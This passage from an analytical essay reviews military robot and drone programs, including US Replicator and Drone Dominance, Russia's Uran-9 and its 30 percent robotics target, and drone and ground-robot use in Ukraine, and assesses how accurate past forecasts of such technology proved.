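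These figures compare well with Replicator's, but deliveries lag behind orders here too. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by mid-June 2026 the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the services. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Plans $450 Million Buy For Drone Dominance’s ‘More Complex’ Phase 3*, the third phase is supposed to provide another 60,000 for at least $450 million, or $7,500 each, with an option for 40,000 more. With the option, the three phases would supply about 190,000. The fourth Gauntlet would have to supply the rest of the 200,000, and if the competitions stay about six months apart, it will take place around the autumn of 2027. Contracts for all 200,000 by the end of that year look achievable, but delivery of them all to troops by then is much less likely.

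The drones are improving, though probably by less than the Pentagon's summary suggests. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 km. In the second, all 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 km, but the other 12 models in the competition did not fly it, so the two results cover different groups.

Price explains much of the Army's change of direction. The money for one Robotic Combat Vehicle would buy 400 attack drones at $7,500 each. The drones cannot hold ground or carry supplies, but the Pentagon knows how to order them in quantity. They also fit the oldest part of the record, because operators flew the 1,858 sorties in the second Gauntlet. A force could acquire all 200,000 drones without delegating a decision to fire.

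The Air Force has a slower and more expensive target of fielding 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). In 2000 Congress asked for at least 30 unmanned combat aircraft by 2010, and none arrived. The new target is more than 16 times larger, but it has a firmer basis because two companies already have aircraft in flight tests and the Air Force has given both designs official names.

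### Ground robots, and the dates that have passed

The ground programs in late 2026 are mostly small or at the prototype stage. The Pentagon scheduled a joint demonstration called GroundBreaker 1 for mid-October at Camp Grafton, North Dakota, where companies would show robots for scouting, resupply, bomb disposal and evacuating the wounded. The ground-robot section of the Pentagon's new online drone marketplace was still under development in August, according to *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026).

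The Army has also picked companies to build prototype robots for delivering supplies and breaching obstacles, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts*. At the Army's main trade show in October, manufacturers displayed uncrewed versions of Humvees, pickups and trucks, but Shephard Media's *AUSA 2026* (2026) noted few concrete opportunities to sell them. Shephard Media's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* reports good news only about the infantry load carriers and deliveries of smaller robots.

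The Army's best chance of an uncrewed armored vehicle may now be the XM-30, its planned replacement for the Bradley, which is supposed to operate with or without a crew. Feickert and Holcombe, in *The U.S. Army’s XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle*, expect the Army to choose between two manufacturers in mid-2027, and the first prototypes have gone to soldiers for testing. The Army had originally hoped to have the vehicle in units by 2026. It could buy thousands of them and never use one without a crew in combat, because the design lets it postpone the decision to remove the crew.

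| Target | Due | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated ground resupply, US Army | 2020 | missed; trials only |
| Load-carrying robots on foot patrols, US Army | 2025 | partly met, mostly under remote control |
| Human-machine teams commonplace, British Army | 2025 | missed |
| Thousands of Replicator systems with troops | August 2025 | missed on the public evidence |
| Unmanned systems in every US Army division | end of 2026 | weeks left |
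| More than 200,000 small drones | 2027 | about 90,000 ordered or planned after two Gauntlets |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | October 1, 2027 | awaiting Congress |
| First unit with Robotic Combat Vehicles | fiscal year 2028 | abandoned in 2025 |
| 500 jet drones, US Air Force | 2032 | flight tests |

The target for the end of 2026 comes from the order Hegseth gave the Army on April 30, 2025, the day before Dean announced the end of the RCV. The order's wording, "in every Division by the end of 2026" (Congressional Research Service, 2026), sets no minimum number. A division of more than 10,000 soldiers could comply with a few quadcopters, so the Army will probably be able to report success.

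Money is less of a constraint than it was for Warner. MeriTalk cites a November 4 Pentagon report that puts investment in unmanned systems over the past year at more than $6 billion, compared with the $100 million reserved by Section 220. The new figure covers air, land and sea, and may include counter-drone weapons, so it gives little indication of how much is going to ground robots.

Hegseth has commissioned another study of how war will change, Project Meridian, with a report due on January 28, 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The study's leaders are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes one of the Air Force's two jet drones and several of the systems chosen for Replicator.

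## Russia's target of 30 percent by 2025, and the robots used in Ukraine

Russia also set a target close to one-third. Later accounts in English, including some written for the US Congress, usually describe it as making 30 percent of Russian military equipment robotic by 2025. That year is over, so the target can now be checked, but the original promise was vaguer than this wording.

The earliest version of the target seems to be in an undated article in Defense Update, a military technology site. The goal was for "remotely-controlled and robotic platforms" to make up about 30 percent of Russian "combat power" in ten years. According to the article, Russia's Military-Industrial Commission, which oversees arms production, had approved the program. A blog reposted the article's opening on January 4, 2016, under the headline *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (The Dragon's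 Tales, 2016), which puts the deadline at about the end of 2025. Army Recognition's *In the future Russian army will be equipped with hundreds of land* gives the same figure for "the next decade" beside an interview with Pavel Popov, a deputy defense minister, but does not attribute it to him.

Neither article cites a Russian document. The most likely basis for the target is a robotics program running to 2025, which Popov announced in December 2014, according to Al Defaiya's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014). Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military robots, said at a CNAS (2020) event that the program was classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it included the 30 percent target. Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* lists two robotics concepts that Russia adopted in 2014, one running to 2025 and one to 2030, which may be why some accounts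 give 2030 as the deadline.

A share of "equipment" can be measured by counting machines, but a share of "combat power" depends on how much each machine contributes, and nobody published a way to measure that. The target also covered remote-controlled systems, so like Congress's goal of 2000 it required no delegation. Russian military writers also use the word "robot" loosely. According to *Russian Robotics*, a study of their terminology, they have applied it to radio-controlled toy cars, model drones and smart missiles, though one group wanted to reserve it for highly autonomous systems with AI.

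Russia's 30 percent target may have been influenced by American ambitions. Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, quote a Russian expert who wrote in 2016 that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30 percent of their combat vehicles by 2030. The US Army's 2017 robotics strategy set no such share. The closest real American figure was Congress's target of one-third, whose deadline had just passed when the expert wrote. Allik and colleagues think fear of falling behind was driving Russian work on robots, and each side may well have been treating the other's ambitions as plans.

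Russian specialists were more cautious than the target implied. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016) reports that Popov promised combat robots able to act independently, but that the military expert Viktor Murakhovsky doubted a serious leap forward was possible until artificial intelligence had developed further. By 2021, according to Allik and colleagues, Russian planners assumed that technical problems would keep the army from making full use of ground robots for another 10 to 15 years, though they expected some use by 2025, particularly in cities.

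### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9, a tracked vehicle of about 12 tons, was the most mature of the Russian combat robots. It carried a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles, and its operators sat in a crewed vehicle some distance behind. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) dates its deployment in Syria to May 2017.

In April 2018 A.P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a defense ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St. Petersburg. His account is more credible than most reports about Russian weapons because he had no obvious reason to make the robot look bad. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* supplies most of the figures below, and SOFREP's *Russia was happy to report that their tank drone fought in Syria* supplies the claimed control range.

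| Part of the system | What Anisimov reported |
|---|---|
| Control range | 300–500 m among low buildings, against a claimed 3 km |
| Radio link | lost 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half |
| Sights | identified targets at no more than 2 km |
| Sensor for spotting enemy optics | found none, and often gave false alarms |
| 30 mm cannon | six delays in firing and one complete failure |
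| Firing on the move | impossible, because nothing stabilized the gun or sights |
| Running gear | unreliable rollers and springs, frequent repairs in the field |

The short control range defeated the purpose of keeping the operators out of danger, because a crew 500 meters behind the robot is well within reach of the anti-tank missiles it was meant to face. The sights also kept the operators from using most of the range of the robot's own missile. According to Defense Update, the latest version of that missile has a range of up to 8 km, four times the distance at which the operators could identify a target.

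Allik and colleagues describe three remedies for when buildings interrupt the robot's radio link: trailing a cable, which can snag; flying a drone overhead to relay the signal; and giving the robot enough autonomy to work without an operator. They thought Russia was pursuing the drone relay and was unlikely to achieve that autonomy soon. The one upgrade they report, from September 2018, raised the number of thermobaric rockets on the robot from six to twelve, although Anisimov had not complained about a shortage of rockets.

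He concluded that Russian combat robots could not yet do their jobs in conventional combat. The Russian army kept the Uran-9 and showed it off in exercises in 2021, but the robot has played no notable part in the full-scale war in Ukraine.

### The target year

According to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025), Defense Minister Andrei Belousov said on April 8, 2025, that industry and volunteer organizations had delivered several hundred ground robots to the army in 2024, and that it would receive significantly more in 2025. TASS is a state agency, and Belousov had reason to choose a flattering number. If "several hundred" means 500, those robots would make up 30 percent of the force only if it had fewer than 1,200 crewed vehicles, and Russia had sent many times that number into Ukraine.

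The heavier machines were further behind. In December 2024 Russia was still developing remote-controlled tanks, including the T-72-based Shturm, according to Army Recognition's *Russia develops new unmanned combat platforms to increase operational efficiency in Ukraine*. Defense Mirror's *Russian Military to get Combat Robots by 2025* (2019) cited one unnamed source for a plan to put Marker, an experimental combat robot, into service by 2025. A few Markers went to occupied eastern Ukraine for trials in 2023, but there is no public sign of regular units using them. Burenok's *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotization of the Battlefield", 2025) still recommended robots as the main remedy for the weaknesses of Russian ground weapons and listed the scientific problems to solve first.

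Measured by equipment, then, Russia missed the target by a very wide margin, but it may have met it in combat power. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander of Ukraine's armed forces, says that drones are responsible for up to 70 percent of the weapons and equipment lost in the war, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. Destroying equipment is only part of combat power, since drones cannot hold a trench, but the uncrewed share of that destruction is far above 30 percent.

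I doubt this makes the forecast correct. Nearly every machine Defense Update described was a ground vehicle, and most were large. Even in 2021, Allik and colleagues, in a careful review of Russian robots, treated the lack of an armed drone as a problem that would be solved by finishing large aircraft such as the Okhotnik, a stealthy jet. Within two years the Russian army was attacking vehicles and infantry with drones that cost a few hundred dollars each.

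### Drones by the million

These are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and flies the drone into the target, where its explosive charge goes off. Soldiers on both sides also use small camera drones to find targets and drop grenades.

The Russian and Ukrainian governments supplied every number in the table below, and both have reasons to exaggerate. The Russian totals cover all types of drones, while the Ukrainian totals cover only FPV drones, so they are not directly comparable.

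| What | Period | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian drones delivered | 2023 | about 140,000 | President Vladimir Putin |
| Russian drones delivered | 2024 | more than 1.5 million | Putin |
| Ukrainian FPV drones bought | 2024 | about 1.5 million | Ukrainian defense ministry |
| Ukrainian FPV drones, planned purchases | 2025 | about 4.5 million | Ukrainian defense ministry |
| Ukrainian ground robots, target | 2025 | 15,000 | Ukrainian defense ministry |
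| Ukrainian ground robots, planned contracts | first half of 2026 | 25,000 | Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov |
| Missions by Ukrainian ground robots | March 2026 | more than 9,000 | Fedorov |

Even if the true figures are half of these, they are far larger than those of earlier programs. The Pentagon promised "multiple thousands" of systems within two years under Replicator, while Ukraine planned to buy more than 12,000 FPV drones a day in 2025.

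The usual estimate for casualties is also about 70 percent. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, gave that figure in early 2025 for the dead and wounded on both sides. Around the same time, analysts at RUSI, a London defense institute, estimated that small drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage to Russian equipment. RUSI is not a party to the war, but its researchers depend heavily on Ukrainian officers for access. The evidence is also biased toward drones because they film their own attacks. If a mine stops a tank and a drone then burns it, the video shows a drone destroying a tank.

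### Ground robots, a few years later

Ground robots spread later than drones, and drones were the main reason they spread. Once drones were watching the roads behind the front, driving supply trucks to forward positions and carrying wounded soldiers back became some of the most dangerous jobs in the war. The Ukrainian 7th Air Assault Corps (2025) lists supply, evacuation, mine-laying, route clearance, reconnaissance and remote fire among its robots' tasks.

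According to *Ukrainian troops to receive 15,000 robots in 2025* (Volokita, 2025), Ukraine's defense ministry signed six contracts for ground robots, worth about $2.4 million, in the second half of 2024, and 31, worth about $145 million, in the first three months of 2025. If the 31 contracts covered all 15,000 robots in the year's target, each robot cost less than $10,000 on average. If they covered only a third, each cost about $29,000, or one-hundredth of what the US Army expected to pay for a Robotic Combat Vehicle.

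Ukraine probably missed the target of 15,000. Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026) calls the 25,000 planned for early 2026 more than double the 2025 total, which puts that total below 12,500. But Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that deliveries exceeded 100 percent of the armed forces' orders (*In 2025, the military's request for ground robotic systems was fully met*). Both can be true if the military ordered fewer robots than the target implied, or if the counts cover different purchases. The 25,000 figure also refers to robots under contract, which will reach units later.

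Fedorov's number for missions is perhaps the more useful one, since it excludes robots sitting in warehouses. Nine thousand missions in March 2026 is about 290 a day, more than three times the rate of American bomb-disposal robots in Iraq, which went on 30,000 missions in 2006. Spread along a front of more than 1,000 km, however, that is roughly one mission a day for every 4 km. It is also less than one mission a month for each robot if most of the 2025 robots were still working. Many had presumably been destroyed or were not yet with units, and some missions may have gone unreported.

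Fedorov aims to have robots carry out "100%" of frontline logistics. Judging by the numbers for March, soldiers were still doing a large part of it.

### Why small machines spread and large ones did not

A drone 50 meters up avoids the ditches and tall grass that stopped ground robots, and a pilot with a camera can handle the remaining obstacles. A drone overhead can also help ground robots in Ukraine by showing the driver the route, and these robots usually cover only the last few kilometers.

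Price changes how armies use a machine. A commander can send five cheap drones at one vehicle and accept that four will fail, but can't use 12-ton robot tanks that way. A large robot therefore has to be reliable before it is useful, which takes years of testing. Officers lost confidence in the SWORDS robots in Iraq after a few unintended movements. When an FPV drone malfunctions, it usually crashes in front of its own side's lines, and the pilot launches another.

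FPV drones began as a racing hobby, and their motors, cameras, batteries and control boards were already on sale from civilian factories, mostly Chinese. CSR North-West's *Роботизация поля боя* (2026), a presentation from a Russian research center, credits the rapid growth to civilian technology, including designs that first came out of small workshops. It says Russia had to rely on these workshops in 2022 because the regular military structures were unprepared. The army scaled up production in 2023. The presentation adds that technology used to move from the arms industry to civilian firms and now moves the other way.

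This also got around the standoff between users and developers that the 2002 committee had described. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers bought hobby drones themselves or got them from volunteers, learned what the drones could do, and created the demand before any ministry had written a requirement. Ukraine later set up a separate branch of its forces for unmanned systems, in 2024, and Russia formed one on Putin's order in autumn 2025, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026).

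Manufacturers also got quick feedback. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukraine directed over 70% of weapon procurement spending* (2026) describes constant contact between manufacturers and troops at the front, and reports that more than 70 percent of the weapons budget went to domestic industry in 2025. This is official promotion of the country's arms makers, but the Russian presentation similarly describes each technical solution as useful for weeks or months.

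Countermeasures to drones also develop quickly. CSR North-West thinks that the two sides reached parity because both could buy the same civilian parts, and that light drones became less effective in 2025 as countermeasures multiplied. A forecaster who only extrapolated drone production would therefore overestimate what the extra drones achieve.

The growth also has not clearly reduced the number of people needed. Each FPV drone needs a pilot's full attention until it hits something, and other people find targets, prepare explosives and repair equipment. Russia's national drone project aims to involve a million specialists by 2030 and to offer a drone course in 75 percent of schools, according to the Estonian service. These people work farther from the enemy, which was Warner's purpose in 2000, but an army short of soldiers still has to find enough people for the jobs.

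### Who steers, and who picks the target

Almost all of this force is remotely controlled. In an ordinary FPV attack, a person flies the drone from launch to impact, chooses the target and decides to strike. Soldiers also drive most ground robots by camera.

Long-range attack drones, such as the Shaheds that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, involve less delegation than their lack of a pilot suggests. Typically nobody steers them after launch, because they follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates. But a person chose those coordinates, and the software only navigates to them.

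Software contributes most clearly in the last part of an FPV attack. Because jamming often breaks the radio link as a drone nears its target, both armies control some drones through a long optical fiber and have fitted others with software that can finish the attack without the pilot. The fiber keeps the pilot in full control, much as it did for the US Marines' remotely driven Humvee in the 1980s. On drones with the software, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows that image for the last few hundred meters. A person still selects the target, but the commander has delegated the final approach, including the chance to break off if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

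Such drones were a small minority in 2025. Auterion, one of the larger Western suppliers, said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by December, enough for less than 1 percent of the 4.5 million FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy. Ukrainian companies also make guidance modules, so the real share was higher, but even ten times as many kits would have equipped about 7 percent.

Interceptors, drones that hunt other drones, may go further. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) relayed a Russian military blogger's description of a new interceptor that launches from a catapult, homes in on its target by itself using AI and rams it. Another Russian model, the Skvorets PVO, supposedly has AI-based "target capture", which could mean that the software searches for a target after launch, or only that it locks onto one the operator has already found. These claims come from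 enthusiasts and manufacturers, and nobody has independently confirmed how well either machine works. Still, interception is a natural task to delegate, because a human pilot has very little time to catch a drone and, like the Phalanx gun's targets, the drone has nobody aboard.

Russian doctrine leaves room for more delegation. Allik and colleagues found that Russian military thinkers generally expected a human operator to keep control of the trigger, but could not tell whether one authorization might cover a whole mission, which would be full delegation. Officially, Russia holds that losing meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons is unacceptable. It also opposes any binding treaty on them. According to Zysk, Russia argued at the UN in 2022 that such weapons can avoid errors that people make out of fear or revenge. Later that year, Putin told his defense ministry that the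 most effective weapons are those that act quickly and almost automatically.

Russia's practice has been more modest than its target. CNAS (2024) found that Russian military writers mostly saw AI as a way to analyze data and help operators and commanders decide. The US Army's T2COM (2025) judged that Russia's AI sector was lagging, despite Russian leaders' calls for more autonomous drones. Most progress is probably coming from outside the traditional arms industry. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that the companies that integrate AI most successfully sell to both civilian and military customers, which gives them more training data.

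Estimates of how much is delegated to machines will probably stay rough, because armies count drones by type and attacks by result. Video of a strike can also look the same whether a pilot or a guidance module flew the last 300 meters.

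## What the cases share, and how accurate such forecasts usually are

The table lists the main forecasts, goals and plans for military robots since 1969, including three by generals that cannot be judged yet. The last column gives the main obstacles, based on public evidence, some of which comes from the officials who ended the programs.

| Forecast, goal or plan | Who, and when | Due | Outcome | Main obstacles |
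|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated battlefield | General Westmoreland, 1969 | 1979 | missed | sensors could not identify people; scattered funding |
| Driverless vehicle at 80 km/h on roads | DARPA, 1983 | 1990 | missed; 20 km/h at best | perception, money |
| One-third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | Congress, 2000 | 2010 | missed; none in service | weak support in the services |
| One-third of Future Combat Systems vehicles unmanned | Congress, 2000 | 2015 | missed | perception, cost, cancelled program |
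| Technology for a vehicle that follows a leader | National Research Council, 2002 | 2009 | a few years late | perception, no validated requirement |
| Technology for a vehicle that finds its own way in combat | National Research Council, 2002 | 2015 | missed | perception, no validated requirement |
| Autonomous robots the norm | Project Alpha, 2003 | 2025 | missed; people steer most of them | perception |
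| 18 armed robots in Iraq | US Army, 2005 | spring 2005 | three in 2007, apparently no shots fired | radio faults, distrust |
| Robots for a quarter of a brigade | General Cone, 2014 | none given | cannot be scored | – |
| 30 percent of Russian combat power robotic | Russian government, about 2015 | 2025 | missed by number of machines | radio links, unreliable heavy robots, changed war |
| Automated ground resupply | US Army, 2017 | 2020 | missed; trials only | driving software |
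| Human-machine teams commonplace | British Army, 2020 | 2025 | missed | no clear public explanation |
| 30,000 robots in a British force of 120,000 | General Carter, 2020 | 2030s | open | – |
| Thousands of Replicator systems | Kathleen Hicks, 2023 | August 2025 | hundreds, on the public evidence | slow buying and production |
| First unit with Robotic Combat Vehicles | US Army, 2024 | fiscal year 2028 | abandoned in 2025 | cost, off-road driving |
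| A quarter to a third of the US military robotic | General Milley, 2024 | 2034–2039 | open | – |

Twelve of these dates have passed, and in no case did the machines arrive on time and in the promised form. Russia's target is the most debatable, because drones account for far more than 30 percent of the destruction in Ukraine.

### Where the programs got stuck

Most of the large ground robots had one of two technical problems, and engineers who avoided one usually ran into the other. Bad radio links held back the robots that soldiers steered remotely, such as SWORDS and the Uran-9, and poor perception held back the ones that drove themselves.

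Other programs failed even though their machines worked. Companies were already making many of the drones chosen for Replicator, but the Pentagon could not buy and receive them fast enough. Officers parked SWORDS behind sandbags after it had passed its safety review.

Cost is probably a weaker explanation than its appearance in several rows suggests. An army can usually find money for something it wants badly enough, so "too expensive" often means that other things ranked higher, as seems to have happened with the Robotic Combat Vehicle.

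Many of the forecasters also started from the existing force and imagined it with some of the people removed. Warner, Cone, Carter and Milley all expressed their forecasts as fractions. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist and Air Force officer, criticized this habit as "fighter with man, fighter without man" at a book launch, according to a transcript published by the Hoover Institution. The robots that did spread mostly replaced something other than a crewed vehicle. Bomb-disposal robots replaced a person in a protective suit, and FPV drones do much of what artillery shells and guided missiles do, so a forecaster counting how many tanks would lose their crews would have missed both.

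War accounts for most of the fast growth, in bomb-disposal robots after 2003 and in small drones after 2022. But war also makes plans obsolete. McMillan and McPhee trace how the Pentagon's requirements for ground robots changed with each conflict. A ten-year program often delivers a machine designed for a war that has ended.

### Why expectations ran ahead

*Bots on the ground* (Rossiter, 2020) concluded that ground robots will almost certainly become a major, perhaps indispensable, part of land warfare. It also predicted that they would keep producing unrealistic hopes of an imminent revolution, as earlier military technologies had. Both predictions have held up so far. Ground robots now carry supplies to the front in Ukraine, while officials missed the targets they set in 2020 and 2023, much as their predecessors had.

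Rossiter's conclusion has no date or number, however, so almost any record would fit it. It is a useful warning about tone, but it doesn't help predict which of two programs will fail.

Schneider (2023), *Investing in Emerging Technologies*, argues that the American military services buy the uncrewed weapons that fit their self-image. The Navy neglected torpedoes, which threatened the big-gun ships its officers valued. The Air Force took on missiles partly to keep them from the Army. Theodore von Kármán, a rocket scientist who advised the Air Force's first general, recalled calling missiles "pilotless aircraft" for that purpose. A technology with no advocate inside a service tends to stagnate, and joint projects that Congress imposes almost never last through several budgets.

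This fits Congress's air goal well. The Air Force and Navy merged their programs for an unmanned strike aircraft, and the Pentagon ended the joint program in 2006. The Navy later tried again but ended up with a drone that refuels other planes. Schneider also thinks Future Combat Systems failed partly because the Army cared more about the vehicles than about the network meant to link them, and underfunded the network.

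Schneider and MacDonald's *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025) develops the argument more fully, covering American uncrewed weapons from the Revolutionary War on. Alongside service identity, it considers the beliefs that the right technology brings sudden leaps in military power and that the American public will not tolerate casualties. Westmoreland and the Project Alpha team held something like the first belief, and Warner's case for his goal rested almost entirely on the second. These beliefs may explain why people set such ambitious targets, while service identity helps explain why the services did so little to meet them.

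Reviewers have found gaps in the book. Wes Hutto, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, thinks outside events often seem to drive the story more than the advocates do. The Predator drone's history supports his view: James Roche, then secretary of the Air Force, recalled strong resistance to arming it until "two buildings fell over" on September 11, 2001. Carl Rhodes, in a review for the Australian Army's research center, wanted more on what commanders needed. The Predator was not the most advanced aircraft available, but it could watch a place for longer than crewed aircraft could. According to a review in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence (2026), the book almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the Predator and would have been the best test of a theory about the armed services.

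Another weakness is that service identity can explain opposite outcomes. The Air Force resisted cruise missiles to protect its new bomber, and it adopted remotely piloted aircraft to keep a mission from other services. Both explanations are plausible in hindsight, but someone who knew only that pilots ran the Air Force would probably have predicted that it would resist remotely piloted aircraft too. Identity also can't explain why the Uran-9 lost its radio link among low buildings in Syria, or why American software struggled off-road. The theory seems most useful for predicting what a service will buy once the machine works.

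Schneider did make a forecast at the launch in March 2025. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities, asked whether he would get his "robot army". She said he would, and that the Marines were most likely to adopt it because they pride themselves on being good at whatever the mission is. Their budget comes through the Navy, which could hold them back. Horowitz said this matched his experience. She gave no date, so her forecast has the same flaw as Cone's.

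### Scoring 81 forecasts

All these explanations start from programs that people remember, often because they failed. Some researchers have instead scored whole batches of forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, gathered predictions about 2020 that five writers or groups had published in the 1990s, in sources including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by a US Army intelligence officer.

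Kott and Perconti condensed these into 81 short statements, such as "a mortar round will be precision guided". Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the Army judged the statements in their own fields, usually scoring them 0 for false or 1 for true but sometimes giving partial credit. At least four scientists judged each statement. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

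The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information, which covered sensors, networks and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical things, such as weapons, armor and vehicles, averaged 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times, or about once in 29 if half-true statements count as false.

Part of the gap comes from how the list was compiled. One source predicted that lasers would not be available on ground or air platforms, while others predicted that a combat aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy another aircraft. The list has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each pair could be true, so the physical group was bound to lose points. Without these four statements, its average would be between 0.67 and 0.72, still well below 0.87.

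Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if, anywhere in the world, a working system had passed its tests (TRL 8), was on sale, or was in use even as an experiment. They chose this test deliberately, because whether an army fields a weapon depends on wars and politics. The test suited their purpose. Kott was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, and they wanted to know whether forecasts could guide research spending. We can learn much less from it about whether soldiers will have the machines.

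For example, one statement says that a tank, gun or mortar will operate unmanned. Six of its eight judges gave it the highest score, three years after the US Army had missed Congress's goal for 2015. They were right under the study's rules, since the Uran-9 alone would have satisfied the statement. But the Soviet Union had sent two battalions of radio-controlled tanks into Finland in 1940, so, read literally, the forecast had already come true half a century before it was made.

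Some of the study's other choices lower the score and others raise it. The judges worked in or before 2018, so they could not have seen anything that appeared in the last two years of the forecast period, which may have lowered the score a little. Kott and Perconti also dropped the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", which penalizes careful forecasters. But they excluded statements too vague to judge, and Army scientists may be generous about technology that the Army is developing. An even higher figure, 89 percent, is the share of statements that pointed to a field with real progress and continuing research money, a standard that a technology can meet for decades without ever reaching soldiers.

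The study also left out inventions that nobody on the list had predicted, which Kott and Perconti call perhaps its most profound limitation. Drones show how much this omission can hide. Three of the five sources foresaw swarms of armed drones destroying ground targets, and another foresaw palm-sized drones sending pictures back to front-line troops. These were good forecasts, but mostly of what drones would be able to do. The surprise in Ukraine was that soldiers could buy useful drones from hobby shops and that factories would make them by the million.

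### Why another study found 14 percent

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported a much lower figure. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38 or 39 percent of the technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of the longer-range forecasts did.

The scoring rules explain much of the difference. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the time between the forecast and its due date. For a forecast made in 2000 for 2015, the event had to happen within four and a half years of 2015, from about the middle of 2010 to the middle of 2019. An event that came too early counted as a failure, just like one that came too late.

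Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success if the technology arrived early. If someone predicted in 1996 that a certain sensor would exist in 2020, and a company began selling it in 2003, they would give the forecast full marks. Fye and colleagues would fail it, because their window for a correct forecast would open only around 2013.

By a rough calculation, the timing rule alone could raise the lower figure from 14 percent to about 50 percent. Out of 100 long-range forecasts, 14 came true inside the window. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. If the other 86 split evenly, 43 events happened before the window opened, and 43 happened after it closed or never. Someone who asked only whether the thing existed by the due date would count the 43 early ones and perhaps half of the 14 as correct, or about 50 in total. This estimate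 is probably too high, because events that never happened would make the late group larger.

The remaining gap of at least 26 points has to come from other differences, including partial credit, the worldwide search and the low bar for readiness. The two studies also assessed different forecasts. Fye and colleagues covered technology in general and removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, while the forecasts Kott and Perconti assessed were all for about 20 years ahead or more.

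The two results are compatible, since forecasters may be fairly good at guessing which technologies will exist but poor at guessing the year. Fye and colleagues similarly found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were better at predicting when. Half of the entries in the table are officials' or experts' judgments about a date ten or more years away, so their dates deserve little confidence.

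*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) supports the distinction between information and physical technology. Albright took 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were "very likely" to arrive by 2000. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these predictions good and timely. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in each of the other eight fields, including defense. Albright suggested that forecasts about computers did better because computers were already becoming steadily more capable and less expensive in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

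Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, although only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

All of these studies have serious weaknesses, and Open Philanthropy's review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that they share many of them. One that matters here is the lack of a baseline. A score of 0.76 would be impressive if an ordinary newspaper reader in the 1990s would have scored 0.4 on the same statements, but poor if that reader would have scored 0.8. The second is plausible, since the list includes statements like the one about unmanned tanks.

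### Estimating the odds for the next target

The success rate of similar past targets is a possible starting point for judging a new one, and Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to use it. If *s* of *n* past targets were met, the estimated chance of meeting the next one is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Adding one success and one failure keeps the estimate from being zero after only a few failures. The formula follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely before the first case.

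Five of the targets in the table are Congress's two goals, the 2015 date for a self-navigating vehicle, the British Army's 2025 goal, and Replicator's deadline. None was met, so the estimate is (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 14 percent. It matches Fye and colleagues' figure by coincidence.

But the table leaves out some targets that went well, as lists of failed predictions usually do. The National Research Council's date of 2005 for a small robot that a soldier steers through buildings was about right. The US Army also met two aims of its 2017 strategy, to give foot soldiers a better view of their surroundings and to improve its bomb-disposal robots. Adding these three to the table gives an estimate of (3 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 40 percent. Using only these three would give 80 percent.

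The arithmetic is equally sound in all three calculations, so the answer depends on which cases one includes. Even the 14 percent estimate is uncertain, because with five misses out of five there is still a 5 percent chance that the true success rate is above 39 percent. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but Congress set two of the five goals in the same section of one law, and two of the five depended on the same Army driving software. If the five cases amount to only three independent ones, the estimate rises to 20 percent.

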